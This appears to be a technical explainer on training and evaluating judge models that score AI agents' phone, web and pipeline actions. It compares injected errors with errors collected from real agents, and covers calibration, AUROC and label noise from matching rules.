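# Training judges of AI agents' actions: real versus injected errors, and the balance of correct and wrong examples

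## How a judge of agent actions is trained and read

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as tapping and typing on a phone, clicking through a website or running commands on a server. A judge is a second model that reads one of those actions, together with the task and its context, and scores how likely the action is to be wrong. Researchers also call it a critic, a verifier or an error detector. Developers use judges to stop bad actions before they run, to pick the best of several proposed actions, and to clean the next agent's training data. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) explains that bad actions should be stopped before they run because many actions on a screen cannot be undone.

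A judge learns from examples of correct and wrong actions. The people who assemble the examples choose whether the wrong ones are mistakes that a real agent made or mistakes that someone inserted on purpose. They also choose what share of all the examples are wrong, and many set it at half.

### One tap on a phone

One task in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs on an Android phone, is to create a timer for 16 minutes and 35 seconds without starting it. In *Bel*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this task to an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. At each step the agent sees a screenshot and proposes an action. It writes a tap as text with two coordinates, such as a click at [412, 1088]. The coordinates don't show which button the tap would hit, so Fan and colleagues draw a translucent red circle on the screenshot where it would land. The judge,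 a model called Jev, receives the instruction, the list of earlier actions, the proposed action and the marked screenshot, along with the question of whether the agent's decision for this step is correct or incorrect. It returns a probability for each answer.

At the eighth step, the agent's first choice was a wrong tap, and Jev assigned it a probability below 0.3 of being correct. Another tap among the agent's samples got more than 0.8. The system executed that tap instead and the run succeeded, whereas the agent without a judge failed the same task. Fan and colleagues picked this step for the wide gap between the two probabilities, so it is more clear-cut than most.

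An action's error score is one minus the probability of "correct", so the wrong tap scored above 0.7 and the right one below 0.2.

### From labelled examples to a score

Fan and colleagues used Jev without further training. Most judges of phone actions are trained for the job, on examples that contain everything in the question above plus the answer. The training prompt in *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contains a description of every permitted action, the task, the action history and the current action, and is accompanied by the screenshot. The judge writes a short critique and ends with Yes or No on whether the action contributes to completing the task. *GAIA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on the actions of real agents to output only one word, "correct" or "wrong", without a critique.

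The labels can be wrong, because a phone task often has several good next steps and an action that departs from the recorded solution may still be right. So Wu and colleagues had human experts label the 738 actions in their test set.

Training works by penalty. For each example, the training program reads the judge's error score, computes a penalty called cross-entropy, and nudges the model's weights so as to make the penalty smaller. Over K examples the average penalty is

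loss = −(1/K) Σ [ yₖ ln sₖ + (1 − yₖ) ln(1 − sₖ) ]

where yₖ is 1 if action k is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and sₖ is the judge's error score for it. (Wang and colleagues write the same formula with 1 for correct.) Only one of the two terms counts for any given example. A wrong tap with an error score of 0.8 costs −ln 0.8, or 0.22. At 0.2 the cost is 1.61, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so confident mistakes weigh most.

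This penalty also explains why the score can be read as a probability. Suppose 100 training examples are indistinguishable to the judge, so it must give them all the same score s, and 30 of them are wrong. The average penalty is then −0.3 ln s − 0.7 ln(1 − s), which is smallest at s = 0.3. Training thus pushes the score towards the frequency of wrong actions among similar training examples, not their frequency in other data.

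Real training does not reach that ideal. *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on robot actions, argues that under cross-entropy training, the predicted probabilities eventually rise with the true ones, even before they match them. If so, a judge can be good at telling which of two actions is worse while its probabilities are still inaccurate.

Some judges are trained only to rank actions. *V-Droid* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains its judge on pairs of actions from the same step, teaching it to score the correct action above the incorrect one. Wu and colleagues rejected this design for judging actions on screens because a comparison forces a preference even when both actions are useless. Comparisons alone also don't tie a score to how often actions with that score are correct, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to read the score as a probability.

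### Reading the score and raising a flag

The usual way to get a score from a language model is to read the probabilities it assigns to its next word. If the two possible verdicts are "correct" and "wrong", the error score is P("wrong") / (P("correct") + P("wrong")). This works only at the position where the model would write its verdict. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026), the original set-up used the wrong position for one model, GLM. The two answer labels together had under 1% of the next-word probability there, so their ratio may not have reflected the answer GLM would give. At the proper position they had more than 99.99%.

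Some commercial interfaces do not release word probabilities, so the judge has to generate a number as text instead. These numbers are coarse. Fan and colleagues prompted a large Qwen model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that each of 107,767 candidate actions was correct. The model output exactly 95 for 56% of them.

A system can act on a judge's scores by flagging every action whose error score reaches a threshold and letting the rest through. There is no special reason to set the threshold at 0.5. Fan and colleagues searched for the threshold that gave one agent, GUI-R1-3B, the most correct steps. Measured on the probability of "correct", the best threshold was 0.80 for Jev, 0.60 for GAIA's second-round judge and 0.10 for GUI-Critic-R1, another trained judge. For a different agent, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the best threshold for the GAIA judge was 0.50. They searched a coarse grid, so small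 differences mean little, but the gap between 0.80 and 0.10 is large enough to show that the same score from two judges can mean quite different things.

### Actions, reasoning steps and whole runs

A judge can evaluate an action before or after it runs. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses one judge for each. The first takes the instruction, the history, the current screen and the proposed action, and assesses whether the action is reasonable. The second compares the screens before and after the action to assess whether it had the expected effect. On 200 steps, they agreed with human experts about 89% and 90% of the time, respectively. *VisCritic* (2026) recommends checking afterwards because the judge can then use the actual outcome instead of predicting it. This is sensible for errors that are easy to undo, such as a mistyped search, but it can't prevent a mistaken payment.

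The two judges can disagree and both be right, because an agent can accurately tap a button that it shouldn't have tapped. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) therefore scores execution and purpose separately, whereas a plain "wrong" label doesn't distinguish between the two.

A process reward model applies the same idea to reasoning. It scores each step, such as a line of a solution to a maths problem, given the problem and the steps before it. People use this term loosely too. Lee and colleagues, for example, apply it to models that score clicks.

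Judging a whole run is a different task from judging a single action. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, built for web tasks, which gives each run a process score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent worked and a separate yes or no on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall earns full process credit but fails on outcome. So a failed run does not show that any particular action in it was wrong, and a successful run may contain several bad actions.

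### The measures, on 100 actions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 100 actions, 20 of them wrong, and a judge gives each action one of four error scores.

| Error score | Actions | Wrong | Correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 33 | 9 | 24 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 17 | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 37 | 1 | 36 | 3% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the first two rows, 46 actions in all. The catch rate is the fraction of wrong actions that it flags, 18 of 20, or 90%; the other two are misses. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of correct actions that it flags, 28 of 80, or 35%. Alarm precision is the fraction of flagged actions that are wrong, 18 of 46, or 39%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves only the top row flagged. The catch rate then drops to 45%, the false-alarm rate drops to 5%, and precision rises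 to 69%.

Accuracy, the fraction of actions the judge classifies correctly, is a poor measure here. It is 70% at the 0.5 threshold, while a judge that never flagged anything would get 80%.

The catch rate is calculated from the wrong actions only, and the false-alarm rate from the correct ones only. Precision depends on both groups, so it changes with the error rate, the fraction of actions that are wrong where the judge is used, even if the other two rates stay the same.

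A judge is calibrated if its scores match how often the actions are wrong. Of the actions with a score of 0.9, about 90% should be wrong, but in the table 69% are. The scores are too high in every row.

Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong action has a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one wrong and one correct action. The wrong action has the higher score in 1,340 of them, counting each tie as half, so the judge's AUROC is 0.84.

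A judge can thus rank actions well but be badly calibrated. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026) measures ranking with AUROC and calibration with the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the error score and the actual outcome (1 for wrong, 0 for correct). Lower is better, though good ranking also improves the score. The judge in the table gets 0.159, while giving every action an error score of 0.2 would get 0.160. If each of the judge's scores were replaced with the true share of wrong actions in its row, the ranking would stay the same and the Brier score would fall to 0.112.

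*Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), which tests judges on agents that manage computer networks, notes that AUROC does not show how much a running agent gains. In its setting, an improvement of only 0.03 to 0.05 corresponded to roughly a quarter to a third fewer misses. An AUROC also applies only to the unit it was measured on, such as a step or a whole run. *R2V Agent* (2026) averaged step scores into a score for the whole run and got an AUROC of about 0.78 on text-adventure tasks but 0.508, close to chance, on terminal tasks. The Brier score on the terminal tasks was 0.276, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The step scores came largely from hand-written rules, so the result is weak evidence about trained judges, but it does show that a run score is not simply the mean of its step scores.

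Papers differ on what "positive" means. In GAIA and OS-Oracle, a positive example is a correct action. For Rosset and colleagues, a false positive is a failed run that the verifier marks as successful. On their internal set of 140 runs, the Universal Verifier has a false-positive rate of 0.01 and a false-negative rate of 0.32 against human outcome labels. From here on, we count flagged errors as positives. By that convention, the verifier catches 99% of the failed runs and raises a false alarm on 32% of the successful ones. Their phrase "near-zero false positives" means that the verifier rarely passes a failed run, not that it raises few false alarms.

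### Two factors in the training set

The wrong half of a training set has a size and a content, and the two multiply:

P(action, wrong) = P(wrong) × P(action | wrong)

The left side is the chance that a randomly drawn training example is this action with the label "wrong". P(wrong) is the training share, the fraction of all examples that are wrong. P(action | wrong) is the mix, the fraction of wrong examples that are this action.

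A builder can change either factor without changing the other. In a set of examples from the timer task, deleting half of the wrong taps at random lowers P(wrong) but leaves the kinds of wrong taps in about the same proportions. Replacing each of the agent's wrong taps with a tap on a randomly chosen button keeps P(wrong) the same but completely changes the mix of errors. The balance of correct and wrong examples sets the first factor, P(wrong), and the choice between real and injected errors affects the second, the mix.

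Two existing judges were trained with similar shares of wrong actions but got those actions in different ways. Wu and colleagues used 162,760 correct and 150,667 wrong actions, so 48% were wrong, and Wang and colleagues aimed for 50%. Wu and colleagues injected errors by rule, for instance by repeating a click that had already worked, while Wang and colleagues collected mistakes that agents had made. Lee and colleagues also inject errors, by prompting a model to spoil an expert's action in one of twelve ways.

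Correct examples also have a distribution of actions, P(action | correct), which tends to depend on the choice of errors. Wu et al. and Lee et al. both inject errors and take their correct actions from existing recordings. In GAIA, the correct actions come from the same agents as the wrong ones.

The invented table shows the effect of the first factor alone. Its scores are exactly what a judge would give if it were perfectly calibrated on a training set with equal numbers of correct and wrong actions, then used on an agent with a 20% error rate. A rescaling called prior correction would calibrate the scores in every row, provided that correct and wrong actions each look as they did in training.

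## How errors are injected, and how closely they resemble real ones

An injected error starts as something correct, such as a tap from a human demonstration or a whole run in which an agent did its job. A rule, a person or a language model then changes it to make it wrong. Labeling the error takes almost no work, because there is a record of what changed and where. But whoever designs the injection also chooses the kinds of error, so the mix of wrong actions in the training set may be very different from the errors agents actually make.

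### Errors made by rule

Wu and colleagues wrote rules to imitate each of four common ways in which agents fail on phones, websites and desktops. They used rules because recorded demonstrations consist almost entirely of correct steps. An agent's own runs do contain errors, but the outcome of a run does not show which steps were wrong.

| Type | What goes wrong | How the rule builds it |
|---|---|---|
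| Failed operation | The agent misses a small change on the screen | Type before clicking on the text field, repeat a click that already worked, or scroll at the end of a page |
| Missing recovery | The agent carries on after reaching an unexpected screen | Find a very similar screen in another recording, insert the step that followed it there, and count every action except "back" as wrong |
| Mistimed stop | The agent stops too early or too late | Cut a recording short and add a stop, or add more actions to a finished one |
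| Wrong element | The agent picks the right kind of action but the wrong target | Move the action to another button or field on the same screen |

The last rule is the most complex. A program called OmniParser V2 finds everything on the screen that a user could tap. Where the app supplies its own list of elements, the rule keeps only detected elements that closely match a listed one, meaning that the area the two share exceeds 70% of the area they cover together. The rule then divides the screen into quarters and takes at most one element from each, which spreads out the wrong targets. In the timer task, it might move a tap from the digit 5 to the alarm tab.

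Replacing a correct click's coordinates with random ones is a cruder way to inject an error than moving the click to the wrong element. Agents do sometimes click just outside a button, but a random click usually lands far from the right one, often on blank space, so a judge can reject it without understanding the task. Clicks on the wrong element are harder to reject because they land on something that responds to clicks.

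A rule can also label a good alternative action, such as closing a pop-up instead of going back, as wrong. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a reason for each label and threw out examples where its verdict contradicted the label. But they had already given GPT-4o the category and cause of each injected error, so its agreement is only weak evidence that the label is right.

*VisCritic* needs a different kind of example because its judge compares the screens before and after an action. One rule for creating wrong examples keeps both screens and replaces the action with a random one from the same run. Another keeps the action and replaces the second screen with one from a different run. A third pairs an action with a second screen nearly identical to the first, to teach the judge to recognize when an action had no effect. The training set of about 202,000 examples also includes steps from real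 failed runs, starting from the estimated point where each departed from the most similar successful run. The full set has about 1.6 wrong examples for every correct one.

The two mismatch rules create situations that a real run can't produce. If an agent taps "Share" when it should have tapped "Order", the action still matches the screens. A judge that has learned to look for mismatches would miss this error, so it must learn this kind from the failed runs. The error-type labels are also rough. They come from the rule that made each example, and they agreed with human labels in 81.4% of 500 cases.

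### Bugs inserted by people

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a programming question and an answer and writes comments on the bugs. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into answers written by ChatGPT and to write an explanation of each bug, as if they had caught it in a code review.

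The contractors had to check that an existing critic model missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both researchers and models to find. It also shifted the mix towards bugs that this critic tended to miss.

McAleese and colleagues did not use unedited answers alone, partly because many of them contain no serious bug, and partly because a contractor rating a critique of an unedited answer may not notice what the critique missed. When a bug has been inserted, the contractor can check whether the critique mentions it.

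They also tested whether the edits were easy to detect by training classifiers on pairs of good and bad code to predict whether someone had tampered with an answer. Small models struggled, and performance improved smoothly with size, which makes a very simple giveaway unlikely. The larger models' success is harder to interpret, because they could have detected the bug itself or some trace of the edit, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

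The inserted bugs still differed from those in ordinary ChatGPT answers. They were more severe on average, and people found them harder to spot. The difference in difficulty arises partly because the comparison used ordinary bugs that a contractor had already caught. McAleese and colleagues nevertheless call the two distributions "quite different" and suggest training models to insert errors closer to a model's usual output.

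### Runs altered by language models

*AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to inject errors into successful runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles work on one task. The agents all use GPT-4o-mini with its randomness turned off, so if a run fails after an error is injected, that error is almost certainly the cause.

A second model, the manipulator, then works from a plan that lists which agents should go wrong and how. The plan draws on 14 types of error that other researchers had derived from more than 150 real failures. When a targeted agent's turn comes, the manipulator either alters the agent's input to induce a mistake or replaces its output with a faulty one, such as code with an infinite loop or a plausible miscalculation. Altering the input produces something closer to an agent-made error because the agent writes the wrong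 step itself, though for a reason that would not arise in normal use.

The rest of the run then continues, and Kong and colleagues keep it only if the whole system fails. This gave them 9,533 failed runs with 24,843 injected errors, about 2.6 per run. The filter makes the labels more reliable but discards many runs. In DyLAN, a system whose agents interact in changing patterns, only 34.1% of the planned injections made the run fail, compared with 76.5% in a system where agents debate. The discarded runs contain errors that did not make the system fail, but a judge of single actions should flag those too. Aegis, however, is meant to train models that read a failed run and identify the agent at fault and the type of error.

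In *CORRECT*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the injecting model a real failure to copy. They pair each successful run with the most similar failed run that people have labelled. GPT-5 works out where a comparable mistake would fit and how to adapt it. They then use a further prompt to generate a new version of the agent's message, which should contain the mistake, keep the agent's style and formatting, and lead to a wrong final answer. They use the resulting dataset, CORRECT-Error, which has over 2,000 runs, to test methods of finding errors. Copying real failures keeps the injected ones plausible, but the copies will tend to leave out any kind of error that isn't in the labelled runs.

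### What injection buys

The main attraction of injecting errors is that it saves labelling effort, because the correct label is known from the start. Yu and colleagues report that experts spent over 30 hours labelling fewer than 200 failed runs for Who&When, a dataset of real multi-agent failures, with disagreement rates above 50%. Kong and colleagues checked their injected labels by having three experts classify the main error in 100 altered runs without seeing the label. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.85 among the experts and 0.81 between the experts and the injected labels.

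Injection also scales easily. *FormalRx* (2026) started with 17,000 mathematical statements paired with correct translations into a formal language, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to write 70,000 faulty variants. Of these, 52,521 (three quarters) compiled and passed a second model's check.

In *Tricky²* (2026), GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model each add exactly one bug from a fixed list of types to a program and output the position of the change down to the character. *Tricky²* accepts that models' natural mistakes would be more realistic, but calls collecting them at scale infeasible because it is often unclear who or what wrote a piece of code and many codebases are closed. These obstacles don't apply to a developer who runs an agent and keeps its logs.

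Finally, an injector can produce as many rare errors as its designer wants. In Aegis, the most common of the 14 types occurs 2,310 times and the least common 1,513 times, so the training set has plenty of each. But types that hardly ever occur in use then take up as much of the training set as everyday ones. This mix will affect the judge's scores if the judge can't tell from an action whether it is a common mistake or an unusual but correct step.

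### Traces of the editing, and errors no agent would make

Suppose a rule puts every wrong click in the exact centre of a button, while the human clicks in the correct examples land slightly to one side. A judge could then do well in training by checking whether clicks are centred. It would flag every click as wrong if it were used on an agent that always clicks in the centre.

Traces can be subtler when a model writes the errors. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) studied multiple-choice questions in which the right answers are real text and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Xin trained a classifier to tell them apart using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Its AUROC was slightly above chance for mathematics (0.584) and science (0.583), but 0.416 for code. In ten code questions checked by hand, each wrong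 answer was the right one with a single token changed, for example < to >. Such a change barely alters the surface statistics, which explains the difference.

A model may not use a stylistic trace even if a classifier can detect it. Xin trained one model on the original questions and another on a version that rewrote both right and wrong answers, then tested whether wrong answers in the original style misled them. Accuracy fell by 0.021 for the first model and 0.027 for the second, so there was no sign that the first had learned to rely on the style. But training was short, with one run for each version, and both models stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had probably learned too little to pick up a shortcut. Xin also trained the models to answer questions, whereas a judge is trained to separate right from wrong, and that training encourages it more strongly to use any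 difference between the two.

Small edits leave fewer traces, and harmless edits can help reveal the traces that remain. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses an injector instructed to make a minimal, fluent change and leave unrelated content alone. The paper also describes experiments that disable individual agents, with one control condition that changes only the presentation. A similar control would suit a judge's training data. If a model rewords or shifts some of the correct actions without making them wrong, the judge can no longer treat signs of editing as signs of error. A developer can also hold back these edited but correct actions to test whether the judge flags them more often than unedited correct ones.

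The other risk is that the errors are too strange or too drastic. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares rules with language models for injecting faults into OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. The language model could use the surrounding code to create faults that would otherwise need a purpose-built rule, but it could also change several things at once or replace too much of the original. A fault that stops a service from starting tests something different from a small one that lets it keep running with inconsistent data. Drastic errors are easy for a judge to spot, so a judge trained mostly on them learns little about the near misses that a competent agent makes. The problem also occurs in well-defined tasks. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports disappointing results even for multiplication and Sudoku.

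### Testing the resemblance

The most direct test of resemblance is to ask people to tell injected errors from real ones. Yu and colleagues showed four experts an equal mix of runs with injected and real failures, without saying which was which. The experts took 47.1% of the injected runs for real ones and recognised 42.3% of the real runs as real, so they were right about 48% of the time, no better than chance. Yu and colleagues also state that 52.9% of the injected runs fooled every expert, which is impossible if only 47.1% of the individual verdicts on injected runs were mistaken, so the exact figures are doubtful. A trained classifier, like the one OpenAI used, is a tougher test, because a judge trained on thousands of examples may pick up regularities that people miss.

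Kong and colleagues used a computer to compare runs with injected errors, from Aegis, to runs with real errors, from the datasets Who&When and MAST-Data. They first removed giveaways such as timestamps and file paths. They then used a language model to turn each run into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

Their first measure is the silhouette score. For each run, let a be its average distance to the other runs of its own kind (injected or real) and b its average distance to runs of the other kind. The run's score is

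s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the overall score is the average over all runs. It is near 1 if the two kinds form tight, separate groups and near 0 if they overlap. The result was 0.11, which means that a typical run was only about 11% closer to its own kind than to the other.

The second measure is the distance between centroids, the averages of all the embeddings in each dataset. The two real datasets were 0.490 apart. Aegis was 0.521 from one and 0.398 from the other, so it was about as far from real data as the real datasets were from each other. That result is reasonable, but it is an easy standard to meet because the two real datasets also differ in their tasks and agents, and a judge trained on one might do badly on the other.

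Neither measure rules out a clear difference between injected and real runs. Suppose each embedding has 400 numbers. The first 399 are random noise with a variance of 1, and the last is 0 for every real run and 10 for every injected one. Two runs of the same kind are then about √798 = 28.2 apart, and two runs of different kinds about √898 = 30.0. The silhouette score is about 0.06, even lower than for Aegis, yet the last number alone separates the two kinds perfectly, and training a judge is a search for features like it.

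Even if injected and real failures have similar embeddings, a judge trained on the injected ones may not recognise the real ones. An embedding summarises a whole run, most of which is about the task, so one wrong step may hardly change it. The judge has to learn what distinguishes wrong actions from correct ones, and injected and real failures can cover the same topics in the same words while their steps go wrong for different reasons.

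In Aegis, Kong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on the injected runs and measured how well it named the agents that made the errors, using F1, which combines precision and catch rate and has a maximum of 100. Its score rose from 35.8 to 76.5 on new injected runs, but only from 49.9 to 51.1 on the real failures in Who&When. Its score for naming the type of error rose by 7 points on injected runs and 8 on real ones, though it reached only 9.9 on the real ones. Who&When also involves different agent systems, so the nature of the errors can't explain the whole gap. With longer training, scores on the injected runs kept improving, while those on Who&When began to fall after two passes through the data. Kong and colleagues suspect that the model was fitting the style of the synthetic runs, but they did not test this separately.

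Another approach sorts the errors into categories and compares each category's share of the injected errors with its share of the real ones. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, do this for faults in data pipelines, the chains of steps that turn raw records into reports. The agents under test have to find these faults. To inject one, a program makes a single change to a working pipeline, such as renaming a column or duplicating a key, and reruns the pipeline to identify what breaks. The real incidents come from public code repositories, where a problem appears before a fix and disappears after it.

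Kwok and colleagues measure the difference with the total-variation distance. If a category makes up a share p of the injected faults and q of the real ones, then

distance = ½ Σ |p − q|

summed over all categories. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no category in common. For the broad families of fault it was 1.0. The injected faults were mostly structural, while the real incidents were almost all errors of logic that raised no alarm. The real sample had only ten incidents, so it could easily have missed some overlap: a family that accounts for 5% of all real incidents would be absent from a sample of ten about 60% of the time. The measure also depends on how finely one draws the categories. Even so, a judge trained on one set would have seen few errors like those in the other.

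Despite this, three models ranked in the same order on both sets. GPT-5 found the cause of 43% of the injected faults and 70% of the real ones, GPT-5 mini 19% and 45%, and GPT-4o mini 11% and 10%. With only three models, the rankings would match by chance one time in six. Kwok and colleagues repeated the comparison with 40 real incidents and three newer models, and the two rankings again matched.

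| Model | Injected faults found | Real faults found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The injected faults in this second comparison came from a wider range of databases, which may explain part of the difference in detection rates. The results on injected faults alone would have been enough to choose correctly between these models, but an estimate from them of how many real faults DeepSeek V4 Flash would find would have been wrong by a factor of eight.

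## How errors are collected from real agents

A developer can also run an agent and collect the mistakes it makes. The mix of errors then comes from the agent instead of a designer's list. But because nobody planted these errors, there is no record of which actions are wrong, so the developer needs another way to label them.

### GAIA's two rounds

Wang and colleagues at Xiaomi and Peking University built GAIA on errors from UI-TARS 1.0 and 1.5, two versions of a ByteDance agent that reads screenshots. They did not need a live phone because they used AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, two datasets of recorded screens and actions from phone tasks that people completed. At each recorded step, the agent receives the instruction, the history and the screenshot, and proposes an action. The proposal is labelled correct if it matches what the person did, and wrong otherwise.

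A click matches the recorded click if it lands within 14% of the screen distance from it. A swipe must go in the same direction as the recorded one. Typed text and app names must match apart from formatting, and commands such as Home, Back and Wait must be identical.

Wang and colleagues kept nearly equal numbers of correct and wrong actions, with 68,200 correct and 69,900 wrong from AndroidControl, and 65,400 correct and 66,800 wrong from GUI-Odyssey. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these actions to make the first judge. In a sample of 300 wrong actions, 64% were clicks, 13% opened an app, 9% were swipes and 4% were typing. These shares depend on the agent's behaviour and the matching rule.

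In the second round, the agents proposed several actions at each step, the first judge picked one, and the matching rule labeled it correct or wrong. This added 41,200 correct and 40,300 wrong actions. Most of the new wrong actions are ones the first judge mistook for correct, so training on them should help a second judge catch errors the first one missed.

### What the judges achieved

The first judge classified 83.19% of actions correctly and the second 83.56%, on a test set that Wang and colleagues collected in the same way from the datasets' test portions. A third judge, which reasons before it answers, classified only 70.82% correctly. But it learned from 30,000 examples by reinforcement learning, while the first judge had about 270,000, so the comparison is weak evidence of how reasoning itself affects accuracy.

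The judges' effect on agents is more informative. In this test, each agent proposes eight actions per step and the judge selects one. The table shows the percentage of GUI-Odyssey steps where the final action matched the recording.

| Agent | No judge | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.0 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 32.9 | 47.8 | 50.2 |
| Doubao | 43.8 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
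| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.2 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.4 | 13.4 | 14.5 |

None of the training data came from the last three agents, so Wang and colleagues take these agents' gains as evidence that the judge generalises. Doubao is a weak test of that because it is the closed version of UI-TARS 1.5. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL are better tests. The first judge raised their scores by 2.0 and 3.5 points, compared with 12.0 and 14.9 points for the two agents it had learned from.

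This gap would be expected if judges work best on familiar errors, but it could have other causes. Wang and colleagues gave UI-TARS only a text history, although it normally also sees up to five earlier screenshots, so the judge had more errors to correct. Agents also differ in how often at least one of their eight proposals is right, and a judge can help only when one is.

The second round added little. On average, the five agents scored 1.3 points higher with the second judge than with the first on GUI-Odyssey, and 0.9 points higher on the harder version of AndroidControl, where the agent gets only the overall instruction. UI-TARS 1.0 did slightly worse with the second judge on that version.

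All these figures are also weakened by the fact that the training labels, the judge's accuracy and the agents' success rates come from the same kind of matching. If two actions are equally good but people usually chose the first, a judge that learned this habit would improve every number above without making the agent any better at its tasks. A separate test, ScreenSpotV2, provides a partial check because the agent must click on a described element, which leaves less room for valid alternatives. On this test, the first judge raised Qwen2.5-VL from 65.0% to 70.4% but lowered UI-TARS 1.5 from 90.8% to 90.2%.

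### The comparison with UI-Genie

In *UI-Genie*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an earlier judge for phone agents. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AndroidControl, that judge added 0.3 points, while GAIA's first judge added 2.8. Wang and colleagues attribute GAIA's lead to real errors.

Xiao and colleagues also trained UI-Genie's judge on real errors. They trained an agent, sampled its actions at recorded steps and compared them with the recorded actions, which is essentially GAIA's method. They injected errors mainly into whole runs, by cutting a run short, splicing in actions from another task or adding steps after the end. They then added to the training data wrong actions that an early version of the judge had accepted, and 59,000 examples from live exploration.

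The two judges differ in many other ways. UI-Genie's judge receives up to five earlier screenshots, while GAIA's receives only the current one. UI-Genie's had 517,000 training examples, about twice as many as GAIA's first judge, and they came from a different set of sources. It chose among ten proposals, compared with eight for GAIA's. UI-Genie's labels require a click to hit the right element, while GAIA's require it to land within a fixed distance of the target.

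Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.9% without a judge in UI-Genie's experiment and 60.6% in GAIA's, so the two evaluations were not the same. When Xiao and colleagues used the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which scored 60.3% without a judge, their judge added 2.8 points, as much as GAIA's first judge added to the 7B model. That comparison isn't fair either, but it shows how much the gain depends on the agent.

The lead is therefore poor evidence that real errors work better than injected ones. A proper test would keep the model, the screens and the labelling rule the same and change only the wrong examples. Wu and colleagues' comparison of wrong examples for OS-Oracle comes closer to such a test.

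### Labels from one recorded path

In one of GAIA's published failures, the first judge had to choose between a click on an app's Back icon and the phone's own Back command. Both return to the previous screen, but only one matched the recording, so the other counted as an error.

A rule can fix known cases like this one. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), which introduced AndroidControl, treats the two Back actions as equivalent, as well as opening an app by command and tapping its name. But no list of equivalents will cover every app. For example, someone looking for a recipe might tap the search bar first, while the recorded action is to type right away.

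*GUI-Libra* (2026) illustrates the problem with a step that has three possible actions: the recorded one, a valid alternative and an invalid one. Matching gives credit only for the recorded action. If an agent switches from the valid alternative to the invalid action, its score stays the same. A judge trained on such labels learns to treat the two as equally wrong.

Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, give a rough idea of how common this is. They corrected AndroidControl's test data in two stages and rescored several agents. The step success of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, rose from 61.2% to 71.7% when a click anywhere on the right element counted as correct. It rose to 76.5% after they also repaired recorded actions, accepted valid alternatives and clarified vague instructions.

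GAIA's 14% rule already counts many inexact clicks as correct, so the second stage is more relevant to its labels. Before that stage, 28.3% of the model's actions counted as wrong, and the repairs reduced this by 4.8 points, about a sixth. The true share of false "wrong" labels could be higher or lower. Leung and colleagues reviewed only tasks that three strong agents had all failed, so they would have missed many wrong actions labelled as correct. Clearer instructions also make tasks easier. Their estimates of the faulty share of the data range from about 30% to over 70%.

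Matching can also be too lenient. The 14% rule goes back at least to *Android in the Wild* (2023), an earlier phone dataset. If distance is measured as a fraction of the screen's width and height, the accepted area around a click in the middle is π × 0.14², or 6% of the screen. That is large enough to include the neighbouring switch in a list of settings. *See, Think, Act* (2025) studies how agents operate such switches. It calls the 14% threshold "overly permissive" for them and uses 4%, which reduces the area to 0.5% of the screen.

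Both kinds of mislabelling distort the judge's scores. Suppose an action is truly wrong with probability p. Let a be the share of correct actions that the rule labels wrong, and b the share of wrong actions that it labels correct. Training then pushes the error score towards

s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

With a = 0.15 and b = 0.05, an action that is certainly correct gets 0.15 and one that is certainly wrong gets 0.95. These scores are inaccurate, but they still rank actions correctly because s rises with p whenever a + b is less than 1.

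In practice, though, the mistakes cluster. If people nearly always used the phone's Back command, *a* is close to 1 for clicks on the Back icon, and the judge learns to flag all of those clicks. This makes the ranking wrong as well, and more data from the same source won't fix it.

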